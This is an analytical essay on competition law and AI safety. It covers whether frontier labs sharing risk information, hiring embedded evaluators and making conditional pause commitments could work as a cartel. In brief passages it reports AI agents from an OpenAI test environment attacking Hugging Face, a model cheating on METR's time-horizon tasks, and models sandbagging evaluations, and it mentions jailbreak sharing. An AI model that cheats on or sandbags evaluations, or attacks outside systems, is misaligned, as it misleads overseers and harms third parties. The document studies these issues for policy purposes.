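| **Start date of a training run** | High, because it shows when a rival's next model could arrive | Low, unless the labs have agreed to a pause that someone must check |
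| **Computation used in a run** | High before and during the run, lower once the model is on sale | Moderate, because checking a compute limit requires it |
| **Expected capability** | High, because it reveals the quality that rivals will have to match | Low for general ability, higher for skills against which others must prepare |
| **Launch date** | High, because it shows rivals how long they can safely wait | Low, unless defenders need time to repair weaknesses the model could exploit |
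| **Dangerous-capability results** | Moderate, and high for detailed scores from unreleased models | High, because similar models may have the same skill |
| **Incidents** | Low, unless the report reveals a long delay | High, because others may be able to prevent the same failure |
| **Vulnerabilities** | Low | High, especially before attackers find them |
| **Test methods** | Low, unless labs also agree how long to test or what score is good enough | High, because another lab's test may find faults that a lab's own tests miss |

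Most of the safety value of sharing comes from information that is of little use to a cartel. A lab can describe an attack that defeats its safeguards without revealing when it will launch its next model. A legal analysis in Mondaq makes a similar distinction. It likens threat indicators, vulnerabilities and incident reports to the technical data that US agencies cleared for cybersecurity sharing in 2014, but treats talks about capabilities, release timing and training investment as closer to what antitrust law forbids.

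Results of dangerous-capability tests are harder to classify. Suppose a lab's unreleased model completes 70 of 100 computer-intrusion tasks, while the best model on sale completes 45. Other labs with similar models should know that this skill may soon appear, but the score also reveals a large technical lead. The lab could report only that the model had passed an agreed danger threshold, and describe the defences that worked against it. Rivals would still learn something, but less than they would from the score. Leaving out the lab's name would help little if only three or four companies could have built such a model.

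Waiting until a model's release to warn other labs would solve most of the competitive problem, since rivals could then test the model themselves, but it would make the warning much less useful. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test environment, so a rule that allowed warnings only after release might have kept other labs from hearing about a similar danger in time.

Timing also matters for OpenAI's proposal that labs publish their perplexity figures. Figures for finished models would mostly confirm what customers and rivals can learn by using the models, but figures for a model still in training would show rivals how fast it was improving and roughly what performance they would have to beat. Publication would let outside researchers check the labs' claims about the pace of progress, but most customers would have little use for the figures.

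### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The largest existing exchange among the labs mostly covers information from the lower half of the table. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* set out three categories:

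- Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- Threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including likely attackers and their methods.
- "Capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

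The agreement also restricts how members may use the information they receive. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the permitted uses include detecting threats, planning for incidents, designing safety tests and improving safeguards, but not pricing, product planning or scheduling training runs.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum credits this with concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures to show how large they were. Felstead noted in 2025 that very few details about how the exchange worked were public.

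The third category needs the most care. Warning other labs that models can now help with a cyberattack is different from telling them how well a particular unreleased model does it. The Forum's published descriptions do not specify how much detail about unreleased models members may share. Limits on how labs use this information are also hard to enforce, because an executive who knows that a rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold cannot forget it when planning the next launch. It would be safer to keep such details within the security teams that need them.

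Forum members may so far be sharing too little. American labs accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, as telling Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. The article supports a bill that its authors helped to shape, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but Meserole's account is specific. Sharing details of suspicious accounts would help a cartel very little, but jointly restricting access to new models, which the article also considers, would limit what customers can buy.

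The Forum's limited membership does not protect competition either. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI does not belong to it, and neither do any startups, but leaving a firm out of information sharing can weaken competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studies an Australian petrol market in which one retailer lost access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement. Price competition then weakened, because the retailer could no longer react quickly and its rivals could rely on it to keep its prices up. Labs can't change a training run as quickly as a station changes a price, so the effect may not carry over. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, and the safety reason to include them is already strong for vulnerabilities.

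### Hardwood, cardboard boxes and air fares

American courts have drawn similar distinctions for a century. In *American Column and Lumber* (1921), the Supreme Court condemned a plan among 365 hardwood producers with about a third of national output, even though the plan itself set no prices. Members reported each sale, their stocks and their estimates of future production to their association. The association circulated the details, and its manager of statistics urged members not to overproduce. Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, the Court allowed an exchange among 22 flooring manufacturers. Their association circulated average costs and figures on past sales without identifying individual companies, and buyers could read the statistics in the trade press.

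Among the labs' proposals, a report of past jailbreaks with the names removed resembles the flooring statistics, while advance notice of each lab's next training run is closer to the hardwood producers' estimates.

*Container Corporation* (1969) involved a less organised exchange. Eighteen cardboard box makers, which accounted for about 90% of shipments from plants in the south-eastern United States, told one another on request what they had most recently charged or quoted a particular customer. Prices were falling and new manufacturers were entering the market, but the Court held that the exchange had still reduced price competition. Labs could not defend a similar exchange just by showing that their models kept improving, because the models might have improved faster without it.

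In *Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard manufacturers telephoned competitors to check the prices that customers claimed to have been offered. The manufacturers said they needed to do this to comply with a law against price discrimination, but the Supreme Court refused to exempt the calls on that ground. It also held that exchanging prices is not automatically unlawful, and that the effect depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Labs may likewise have a safety reason to talk to one another that does not excuse everything they discuss.

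Courts have applied the same reasoning to wages. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee alleged that 14 oil companies had held down salaries by exchanging detailed information about current and future pay for managers and technical staff. The employees could not see the data. A federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed under the rule of reason, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The exchange itself could be challenged even if the companies had not agreed on salaries.

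The airlines in *Airline Tariff Publishing* exchanged information through a database that travel agents could also see. The Justice Department alleged that eight of them had announced fare increases in advance, watched whether rivals followed, and then revised or withdrew them. Travellers could not yet buy tickets at the new fares, so the announcements were more useful to competitors than to customers. The case ended in 1994 with a settlement that restricted such announcements, and no court decided whether the airlines had broken the law. A lab could similarly announce a tentative launch date and move it after seeing how its rivals reacted.

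In recent cases about pricing software, two federal appeals courts have also focused on whether the software combines competitors' non-public information, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). In July 2026, one of the courts revived a claim against casino hotels that had allegedly fed confidential pricing data into shared software. Labs that sent their training plans to a common service would similarly have to show what the service did with them, even if the labs had never contacted one another directly.

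### The European rule

European law is stricter about exchanges of future plans. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) explains that exchanging information can itself amount to an agreement or a concerted practice (coordination that falls short of an agreement). The leading case, *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), arose from a single meeting in June 2001, where representatives of five Dutch mobile operators discussed cutting the commissions they paid dealers for selling phone subscriptions.

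The EU's Court of Justice held that an exchange of information has an anticompetitive object if it can remove uncertainty about what the participants intend to do, including when and by how much they will change their conduct. Authorities do not then have to prove that consumers paid more. One meeting can be enough, and the court presumes that companies that remain in the market take account of what they heard, unless they show otherwise. Labs could therefore break EU competition law by discussing the start dates of their next training runs on a single call.

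Applying this rule, the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat exchanges about intended prices, future production capacity and future product characteristics that matter to consumers as especially serious. An AI model's expected capability fits the last category well, and planned computing power could count as production capacity. The guidelines also warn that a company can infringe the rules by disclosing its plans to a competitor that accepts the information, even if the competitor discloses nothing in return.

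Sharing a jailbreak or a method for testing a model's safeguards would not normally reveal a lab's product plans or timetable. Sharing dangerous-capability results might, since a failed test may show that a lab will have to delay its launch. Labs could anonymise and aggregate their data, as the carmakers had to in the AdBlue case. With so few frontier labs, this would probably work better for incident statistics than for the results of individual models.

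## Outside evaluators as monitors of a pact

Labs that exchange training figures still have to trust one another, but an evaluator embedded in a lab can check its figures directly. An evaluator who discovers a secret training run in its third week shortens the detection lag by the same amount whether the labs agreed to slow down to avoid a disaster or to save money. The effect on competition depends on what the evaluators can see and who hears about it.

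### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic has offered the most access. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. The company's first partner was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

In October, Anthropic also gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to its internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, their access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead described these three categories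 as grounds for redacting METR's reports. The difference matters commercially because evaluators who have seen a model's architecture can remember it even if their report leaves it out.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the sensitive information to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. But information about computing power and training is also what a cartel would most want to know.

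OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of them can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo Research, one of the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

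| Evaluator | Work | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | Review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Four months of work on whether models could covertly subvert their developers' intentions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
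| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR will also examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that none of them would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They would be poor monitors of a pact for the same reason. A six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests would give a rival little information about whether the company was training faster than agreed.

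### Who pays, and who controls the findings

Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, but AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Anthropic announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, though The American Conservative described the deal as a $1 billion payment from Anthropic to Accenture.

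METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although labs give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In September, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter proposing, as minimum conditions, that frontier labs not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on what evaluators find.

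These conditions would make evaluators more useful to the public, but also to a cartel. An evaluator that needs a lab's money might overlook a breach, so rivals would have little reason to rely on its reports.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish, partly because they feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports.

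Even a willing lab can slow an evaluator down. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

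### One finding, three routes

Suppose labs A and B have agreed to limit the computing power they use in each training run. An evaluator inside A discovers in the third week that a run will exceed the limit by 50%. Without the evaluator, B would learn of the breach only when A released the model nine months later.

If the evaluator tells only A's managers, they may reduce the run or continue it. B still learns nothing for nine months, so the evaluator hasn't made it easier for the labs to police each other. Goodfire's work is closest to this arrangement.

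If the evaluator tells a government, the result depends on the government's powers. Where the law sets the limit, officials can order A to stop, and B does not need to retaliate or even know about the breach. Bank supervisors, which Amodei cited as a precedent for embedded evaluators, report to a public authority. Officials can also review whether the limit still protects the public, which labs have little reason to do if they profit from it. But if the limit is only a private promise, officials may only be able to warn A.

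Governments already test some AI systems by agreement with the labs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to ChatGPT Agent. The Center later found two new security vulnerabilities in it. This work helped make the product safer without giving any rival a way to monitor OpenAI's training.

If the evaluator tells B about a breach, B can start a larger run of its own within weeks, so the labs can police each other. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported in August 2025 that the two companies had tested each other's public models and published the results. Those tests would not have revealed such a breach, because the models were already public and neither company had to reveal what it was training next.

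Publication also informs B, but with a delay. The dates in METR's *Updates* suggest how long it might be. METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, and reviews of two parts of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. On this schedule, B would learn of a breach two or three months after A had written it up, still much sooner than nine months after the run began.

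What evaluators publish matters as much as when they publish it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Customers and regulators can use that finding, but rivals cannot learn from it how much computing power Anthropic is using. A certificate that every lab has kept to a common limit would be less useful to customers and much more useful to a cartel. Even if it contained no trade secrets, it would give the cartel's members confirmation from a source they trust that their rivals are holding back.

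### The Sugar Institute

American sugar refiners set up a monitor of this kind in the late 1920s. Their trade association, the Sugar Institute, required each refiner to announce its prices and terms openly and to grant no secret discounts, but it did not fix prices or output. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied detailed notes of the Institute's weekly meetings and found that the refiners had raised prices by making their business practices uniform.

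Uniform practices helped because a refiner can hide a discount in many parts of a deal. For example, it might charge the announced price but pay for the customer's storage. Once every refiner offers the same terms, any unusual favour stands out. Labs could similarly make breaches easier to detect by agreeing on what counts as a training run and how to report its computing power. A common format would help safety evaluators for the same reason.

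The Institute also investigated accusations of cheating, and members used its meetings to explain conduct that others might have mistaken for cheating. Genesove and Mullin found that refiners sometimes cheated but the others retaliated only to a limited extent. Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, the refiners could investigate before starting a price war. An evaluator inside a lab could likewise examine a surprisingly good model before the lab's rivals abandoned their restraint.

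In 1936 the Supreme Court upheld most of a decree against the Sugar Institute. It objected less to the refiners announcing their prices than to the steps they had taken to hold one another to those prices. By analogy, a lab that publishes its training figures and remains free to change its plans is in a stronger legal position than one that submits to checks on whether it has followed a common plan.

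### AC-Treuhand and the common auditor

The Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand secretly ran cartels for clients including producers of heat stabilisers, chemicals that protect plastics during processing. It organised the producers' meetings, collected and circulated their sales figures, and offered to mediate when they disagreed. AC-Treuhand sold no stabilisers itself, but the European Commission fined it a total of €348,000 in 2009, and the EU Court of Justice upheld the fines in 2015.

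The court held that a company can break the ban on anticompetitive agreements without trading in the market concerned. AC-Treuhand was liable because it had actively contributed to the cartels and knew exactly what they were for. The court's adviser, Advocate General Nils Wahl, had recommended the opposite result, arguing that a consultancy cannot restrict competition in a market where it exerts no competitive pressure.

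An evaluator that tests models for dangerous skills, and knows of no agreement among the labs, is in a very different position from AC-Treuhand. It would resemble AC-Treuhand more closely if it calculated how far each lab had strayed from a common limit and reported the result to the others. AC-Treuhand told the members of an earlier cartel, in organic peroxides, how far their market shares differed from the agreed quotas.

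The labs could also be liable for coordinating through an evaluator. Competitors that coordinate through a common partner form what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The partner is the hub, its dealings with each competitor are the spokes, and an understanding among the competitors is the rim. Without a rim, US courts generally find several separate agreements instead of one conspiracy.

Courts can infer the rim, meaning the agreement among the competitors, from circumstantial evidence. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a group of Texas cinemas sent the same letter to eight film distributors and named all eight as recipients. He asked them, among other things, to require a minimum ticket price when other cinemas later showed their films. Each distributor knew that the others had received the letter, and the plan made commercial sense only if they all went along. The Supreme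 Court held that these facts were enough to find an agreement among the distributors, even without direct evidence that they had spoken to one another.

Some evaluators already serve several rival labs. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes a statement by Anthropic that Accenture will work with other developers in similar roles. If each lab hires the same evaluator for its own safety tests, each has an agreement with the evaluator but none with the other labs (in antitrust terms, spokes without a rim). That changes if each lab promises the evaluator to stay below the same limit, knowing that the others have made the same promise and that keeping to the limit makes commercial sense only if they do too.

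Felstead considered a common auditor more defensible than a direct pausing agreement. However, Felstead noted that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection that make any pause more effective also help prove that the labs have an agreement and what its terms are.

An evaluator shared by several labs can reduce the danger by keeping what it learns about one lab from the others. METR (2026) says it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers assigned to a model see its output. It also warns staff against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because listeners could infer by elimination what it does have access to. The same problem would arise if an evaluator certified three labs out of four and declined to comment on the fourth.

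Secrets can also leak through theft. In an account of its security, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March 2026 and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. Labs and evaluators have discussed stricter separation, including a rule that evaluators embedded at one lab may not work at another at the same time. That would make leaks less likely but would also make it harder to compare labs by the same standard.

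### Measurement error and false alarms

Someone monitoring prices can read invoices, but an evaluator has to estimate a model's capability from a limited set of tests. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

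At a doubling time of about four months, which Felstead attributed to METR, these estimates are about 18 months of progress apart. If a pact had capped the time horizon at 24 hours, the same model could have been well within the limit or at more than ten times the limit, depending on the estimate used. The labs could agree on a scoring rule in advance, but each would prefer a rule that favoured its own models.

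Agreeing on a rule would not remove random error. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations of more complex systems introduce many more sources of variation into the result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research added that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings tested.

An invented example shows how such error could break up a pact. Four labs agree to keep their models at or below 100 on a capability index, and all stay exactly at 100. Every quarter, an evaluator measures each lab with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The labs resume racing if any score exceeds an agreed alarm level. The table shows how often they would resume racing when no lab had breached the pact, and how likely the evaluator would be to catch a lab whose true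 level was 110.

| Standard deviation of error | Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm | Chance of catching the breach each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 points** | 108.2 | 16 months | 64% |
| **5 points** | 111.6 | 6 years | 37% |
| **2.5 points** | 105.8 | 6 years | 95% |

With the lower alarm level in the first row, the pact would break down after 16 months on average even if no lab cheated. Raising the level to 111.6 makes false alarms much rarer, but the evaluator then needs about eight months on average to catch the defector, instead of about five. Measurement error therefore lengthens the detection lag even if the evaluator always reports on time. Halving the error largely solves both problems, for safety pacts and cartels.

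After an alarm, the labs could ask the evaluator to repeat the test or examine the training records before they start racing, much as the Sugar Institute investigated accusations. This would prevent many false alarms, but it would give a lab that really had defected a little more time.

Some evaluation errors are deliberate. A lab benefits from high scores when it advertises a model, but a capability ceiling gives it a reason to want low ones. METR has compiled examples of models undermining evaluations, including by sandbagging (deliberately performing below their ability). Repeating the test would not reveal sandbagging if the model underperformed every time, but an evaluator who could also examine the training process would be more likely to notice it.

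### Verifying computing power

Computing power is easier to measure than capability because using it leaves physical traces. Much of the research published in 2025 and 2026 on verifying its use concerns treaties between states, but many of the methods could also apply to companies. Inspectors can count chips and compare a data centre's electricity use with the work its owner has declared. They can also require a lab to save checkpoints and training records, and can then rerun a randomly chosen part of the training to see whether it produces the next checkpoint.

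Other proposals rely on secure hardware. Chips could keep a tamper-resistant record of their use or block work that breaks an agreed rule, as in the hardware-enabled guarantees that researchers have proposed for international pacts. Such systems would need further development and testing before rivals could rely on them. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections need no new hardware, but they work only if employees know about the breach and are willing to report it.

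All these methods can miss a lab's undeclared computers. Training is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. An embedded evaluator could help with both problems by comparing a lab's records with its cloud bills and with what its engineers say they are working on.

Some of the research aims to let a lab prove compliance without revealing anything else. A system might confirm that a training run stayed below the limit while hiding the model's design and the exact amount of computing power used. This would protect trade secrets and give rivals less help in planning their own launches, but they would still learn that the lab was holding back.

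Verifying limits on computing power also suits a cartel better than a safety pact in one respect. It gives labs good assurance that their rivals are not outspending them, but it gives the public weaker assurance of safety, because better training methods can make models more capable without more computing power.

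## Conditional commitments and the punishment of defectors

An evaluator can help catch a defector, but the other labs still have to punish it. A firm can announce on its own, in advance, how it will respond to a defection. Such an announcement can soften competition even if the firm addresses it to customers who welcome it.

### A promise to match

Suppose one of the two petrol stations, A, puts up a sign promising to match any lower price across the road. Both still charge £1.50 and earn £500 a day. If B now cuts its price to £1.49, A's customers stay and claim the same price. B sells the same 5,000 litres at a margin of 9p and earns £450. Without the sign, it would have earned £900 a day until A reacted. The sign therefore removes B's reason to cut its price, without A speaking to B.

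A's sign works less well if claiming the lower price is a nuisance. If more than about one in nine of A's customers would rather cross the road to B than ask A for the lower price, B profits from the cut. The sign also doesn't stop A from undercutting B. To prevent that, B needs its own sign or has to react quickly enough.

Suppliers put similar promises, called meeting-competition clauses, into long-term contracts. Salop (1982), in *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination*, pointed out that a customer must report a rival's lower offer to get it matched, so the supplier learns of discounts that would otherwise stay secret. The clause also makes it safer to raise prices. If A raises its price to £1.60 while B stays at £1.50, A's customers claim £1.50 and A loses no sales while it waits for B to follow. Some contracts let the supplier release the customer instead of matching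 the offer. A contract without that option deters rivals more, because the supplier has to match even when it would rather not.

A most-favoured-customer clause reduces the seller's own incentive to cut prices. The seller promises a customer a refund if it later charges anyone else less. Suppose a maker of power-station generators has nine orders at £10 million each, and could win a tenth by charging £9 million for a machine that costs £7 million to build. The tenth sale would bring in a profit of £2 million, but refunds on the other nine orders would cost £9 million, so the maker does not cut its price. The US Justice Department alleged that such clauses had helped General Electric and Westinghouse to coordinate.

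A firm that adopts this clause alone binds only itself, yet the economist Thomas Cooper proved that it can still gain. In Salop's illustration, two firms would each earn 70 by competing, but if one adopts the clause, it earns 80 and its rival earns 130. The rival gains more because it can charge slightly less while the firm with the clause holds its price. However, the clause also makes it expensive for a firm to retaliate when a rival discounts to a few customers, because the firm must extend every discount to all of its own.

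Customers accept these clauses because each values the protection and ignores the effect on the prices other customers pay. Customers may also have good commercial reasons to want the clauses, and Salop did not try to weigh those benefits against the harm.

### What the labs have promised

In its June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so", and if it could verify this. In form, this is an announced trigger strategy, a plan to hold back as long as the others do. A rival that believed Anthropic would expect that holding back could lead Anthropic to do the same, and that resuming would lead Anthropic to resume too.

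Friedman's strategy starts with everyone holding back, though, whereas Anthropic would wait for the others. If every lab made the same promise, they could all go on racing without breaking it. The condition is also hard to meet. According to Felstead, Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause requires several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. Anthropic argued that a lone pause would do little except change which lab was in front. Two or three American labs could not meet this condition alone, so the statement is a poor basis for a private understanding among them. By November, Amodei considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, which gave rivals even less reason to plan around one. He did write that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but that promise does not depend on what rivals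 do.

OpenAI's main conditional commitment concerns safeguards and appears in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing severe risks. If another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. Before doing so, it would have to rigorously confirm the facts. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

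Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to consider releasing a model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The provision's conditions make it narrower than that, although OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of them. The text may soon change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version on 1 September, when the company classified Astra as its first model with critical cyber capability.

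Like the petrol station's sign, this provision could reduce the gain from defecting. A lab that cuts its safeguards may reach the market sooner or turn away fewer customers, and it would lose part of that advantage if OpenAI relaxed its own requirements. But OpenAI's response would be optional, slow and partial, whereas a cartel would want it to be automatic and quick. More importantly, a rival that improved its models twice as fast with good safeguards would not trigger the provision. The provision therefore cannot hold capability down, and mainly gives OpenAI an excuse to relax its requirements.

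That could still damage safety. If one careless lab had safeguards worth 4 out of 10, OpenAI could in principle lower its own from 9 to 5, and so could every other lab with a similar policy. The condition about overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but each lab might judge its own contribution negligible even if the combined increase in risk was large.

Farrell argues in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects* that trigger strategies require careful coordination among firms if they are purposive, but not necessarily otherwise. A threat to flood the market after a rival's breach, made to deter that breach, would be purposive. OpenAI's provision seems closer to non-purposive, since it describes an adjustment the company might make for its own reasons. Rivals can still foresee the adjustment and take it into account.

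By Cooper's logic, a lab could also profit from an unconditional promise to restrain only itself, if its rivals then felt less need to hurry. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help develop its successors. That is probably too short to affect rivals much, but a promise to wait a year might.

OpenAI's most recent proposal leaves open how defectors would be punished. Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company argued that common standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*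 (2026) noted that the proposal did not specify how to enforce the limits.

The proposed measure, perplexity, would also make a poor trigger for retaliation. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore get ahead through better reasoning without triggering retaliation, or trigger it just by calculating perplexity differently.

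### Racing as a punishment

A petrol station can change its price in minutes, but a lab that learns of a defection may need months to train a better model. If labs agreed to delay releases but kept training, each would have a finished model ready and could launch it within days of a rival's breach. They could therefore punish a breach of a release pause much faster than a breach of a training pause.

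However, a model that a lab has held back for safety reasons is awkward to use for retaliation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. To launch the model in retaliation, OpenAI would have to abandon those standards or use the provision in its framework that allows it to lower them.

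Racing also has to last long enough to cancel the defector's gain. In the earlier example, a lab earns 10 by defecting, 5 by holding back and 2 when everyone competes, so it gains 5 from a single period of defection and loses 3 in each period of racing. If the discount factor is 0.9, the present value of its loss is 2.7 after one period of racing and 5.1 after two. The others must therefore race for at least two periods. But each of them also loses 3 a period, and after the first they would all earn more by holding back again, so a lab that expects them to stop racing early will defect.

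A lab that fears an accident is more tempted to forgive a defector. In the assurance game set out earlier, a lab whose rival races does better by racing too, so its threat to race is credible. But if a second racer added enough to the danger, the lab would do better to hold back, and a reckless rival could defect without fearing retaliation. The labs most worried about catastrophe may therefore be the least able to punish others by racing, although they also need the least deterrence themselves.

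A cartel can raise its prices again after a price war, but labs cannot fully undo a race. A lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published. Even after a withdrawal, rivals will know that the capability is possible and may have copied some of it. A pact could therefore resume only at a higher level of capability.

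Labs that mainly wanted to save money could accept that, because they would have lost some profit but could start holding back again from the new level. But in a safety pact, the punishment adds to the danger the pact was meant to reduce. Unlike a price war, which benefits customers, a race might harm people who never use the product.

### Other ways to punish

The labs could avoid this problem with a penalty that does not involve racing. In another of Salop's examples, two firms each earn 100 at a high price, and either could earn 140 by undercutting the other. Each separately promises to pay an outside party 50 if it undercuts and its rival does not match the lower price. Undercutting would then earn only 90, so neither firm does it. A lab could similarly deposit money with an independent body and forfeit it for exceeding a limit. With profits of 10 and 5, a deposit slightly above 5 would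 deter a lab from defecting if the others responded after one period, even if they never raced. The threat would be credible because nobody would have to harm themselves to carry it out. But such deposits would work just as well for a cartel, and a court might refuse to enforce them if the underlying restraint was unlawful.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum could instead stop sharing safety information with a lab that broke a pact. This would cost them little money, but without their warnings the lab would be more likely to have an accident, and it would probably stop sharing its own discoveries with them. Withholding minor information would hardly deter anyone, and the threat is least credible for the most important information, because withholding a warning about a serious vulnerability would endanger people outside the dispute.

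Bad publicity is easier to threaten because the other labs may gain from it. Amodei describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is an interested party and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. It is also ordinary competition, since labs are trying to attract staff and customers by being safer. But labs cannot use publicity to punish a secret training run until someone reveals it, and a lab with a much better model may tolerate the criticism. Labs could also use publicity to shame a rival merely for improving its products quickly.

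A government could punish a defector more heavily, for example by withholding contracts, without making other labs race. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among labs together with government interventions "that shift incentives". A secret cartel could not ask a government to punish defectors, but labs that restrained themselves openly could lobby for it.

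The threat is credible only if the government wants to slow the defector down. OpenAI says governments increasingly see advanced AI as important to national security. A president who rejected a slowdown might reward the lab that had pulled ahead, especially if it had broken only a private promise. A legal limit with fixed penalties would make the threat more credible, because officials would have less freedom to excuse a favoured company.

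### The Ethyl case

In the Ethyl case, the FTC tried to stop firms from using facilitating practices that each had adopted on its own. Salop had worked on the case at the FTC and used the names of the two main companies in his examples.

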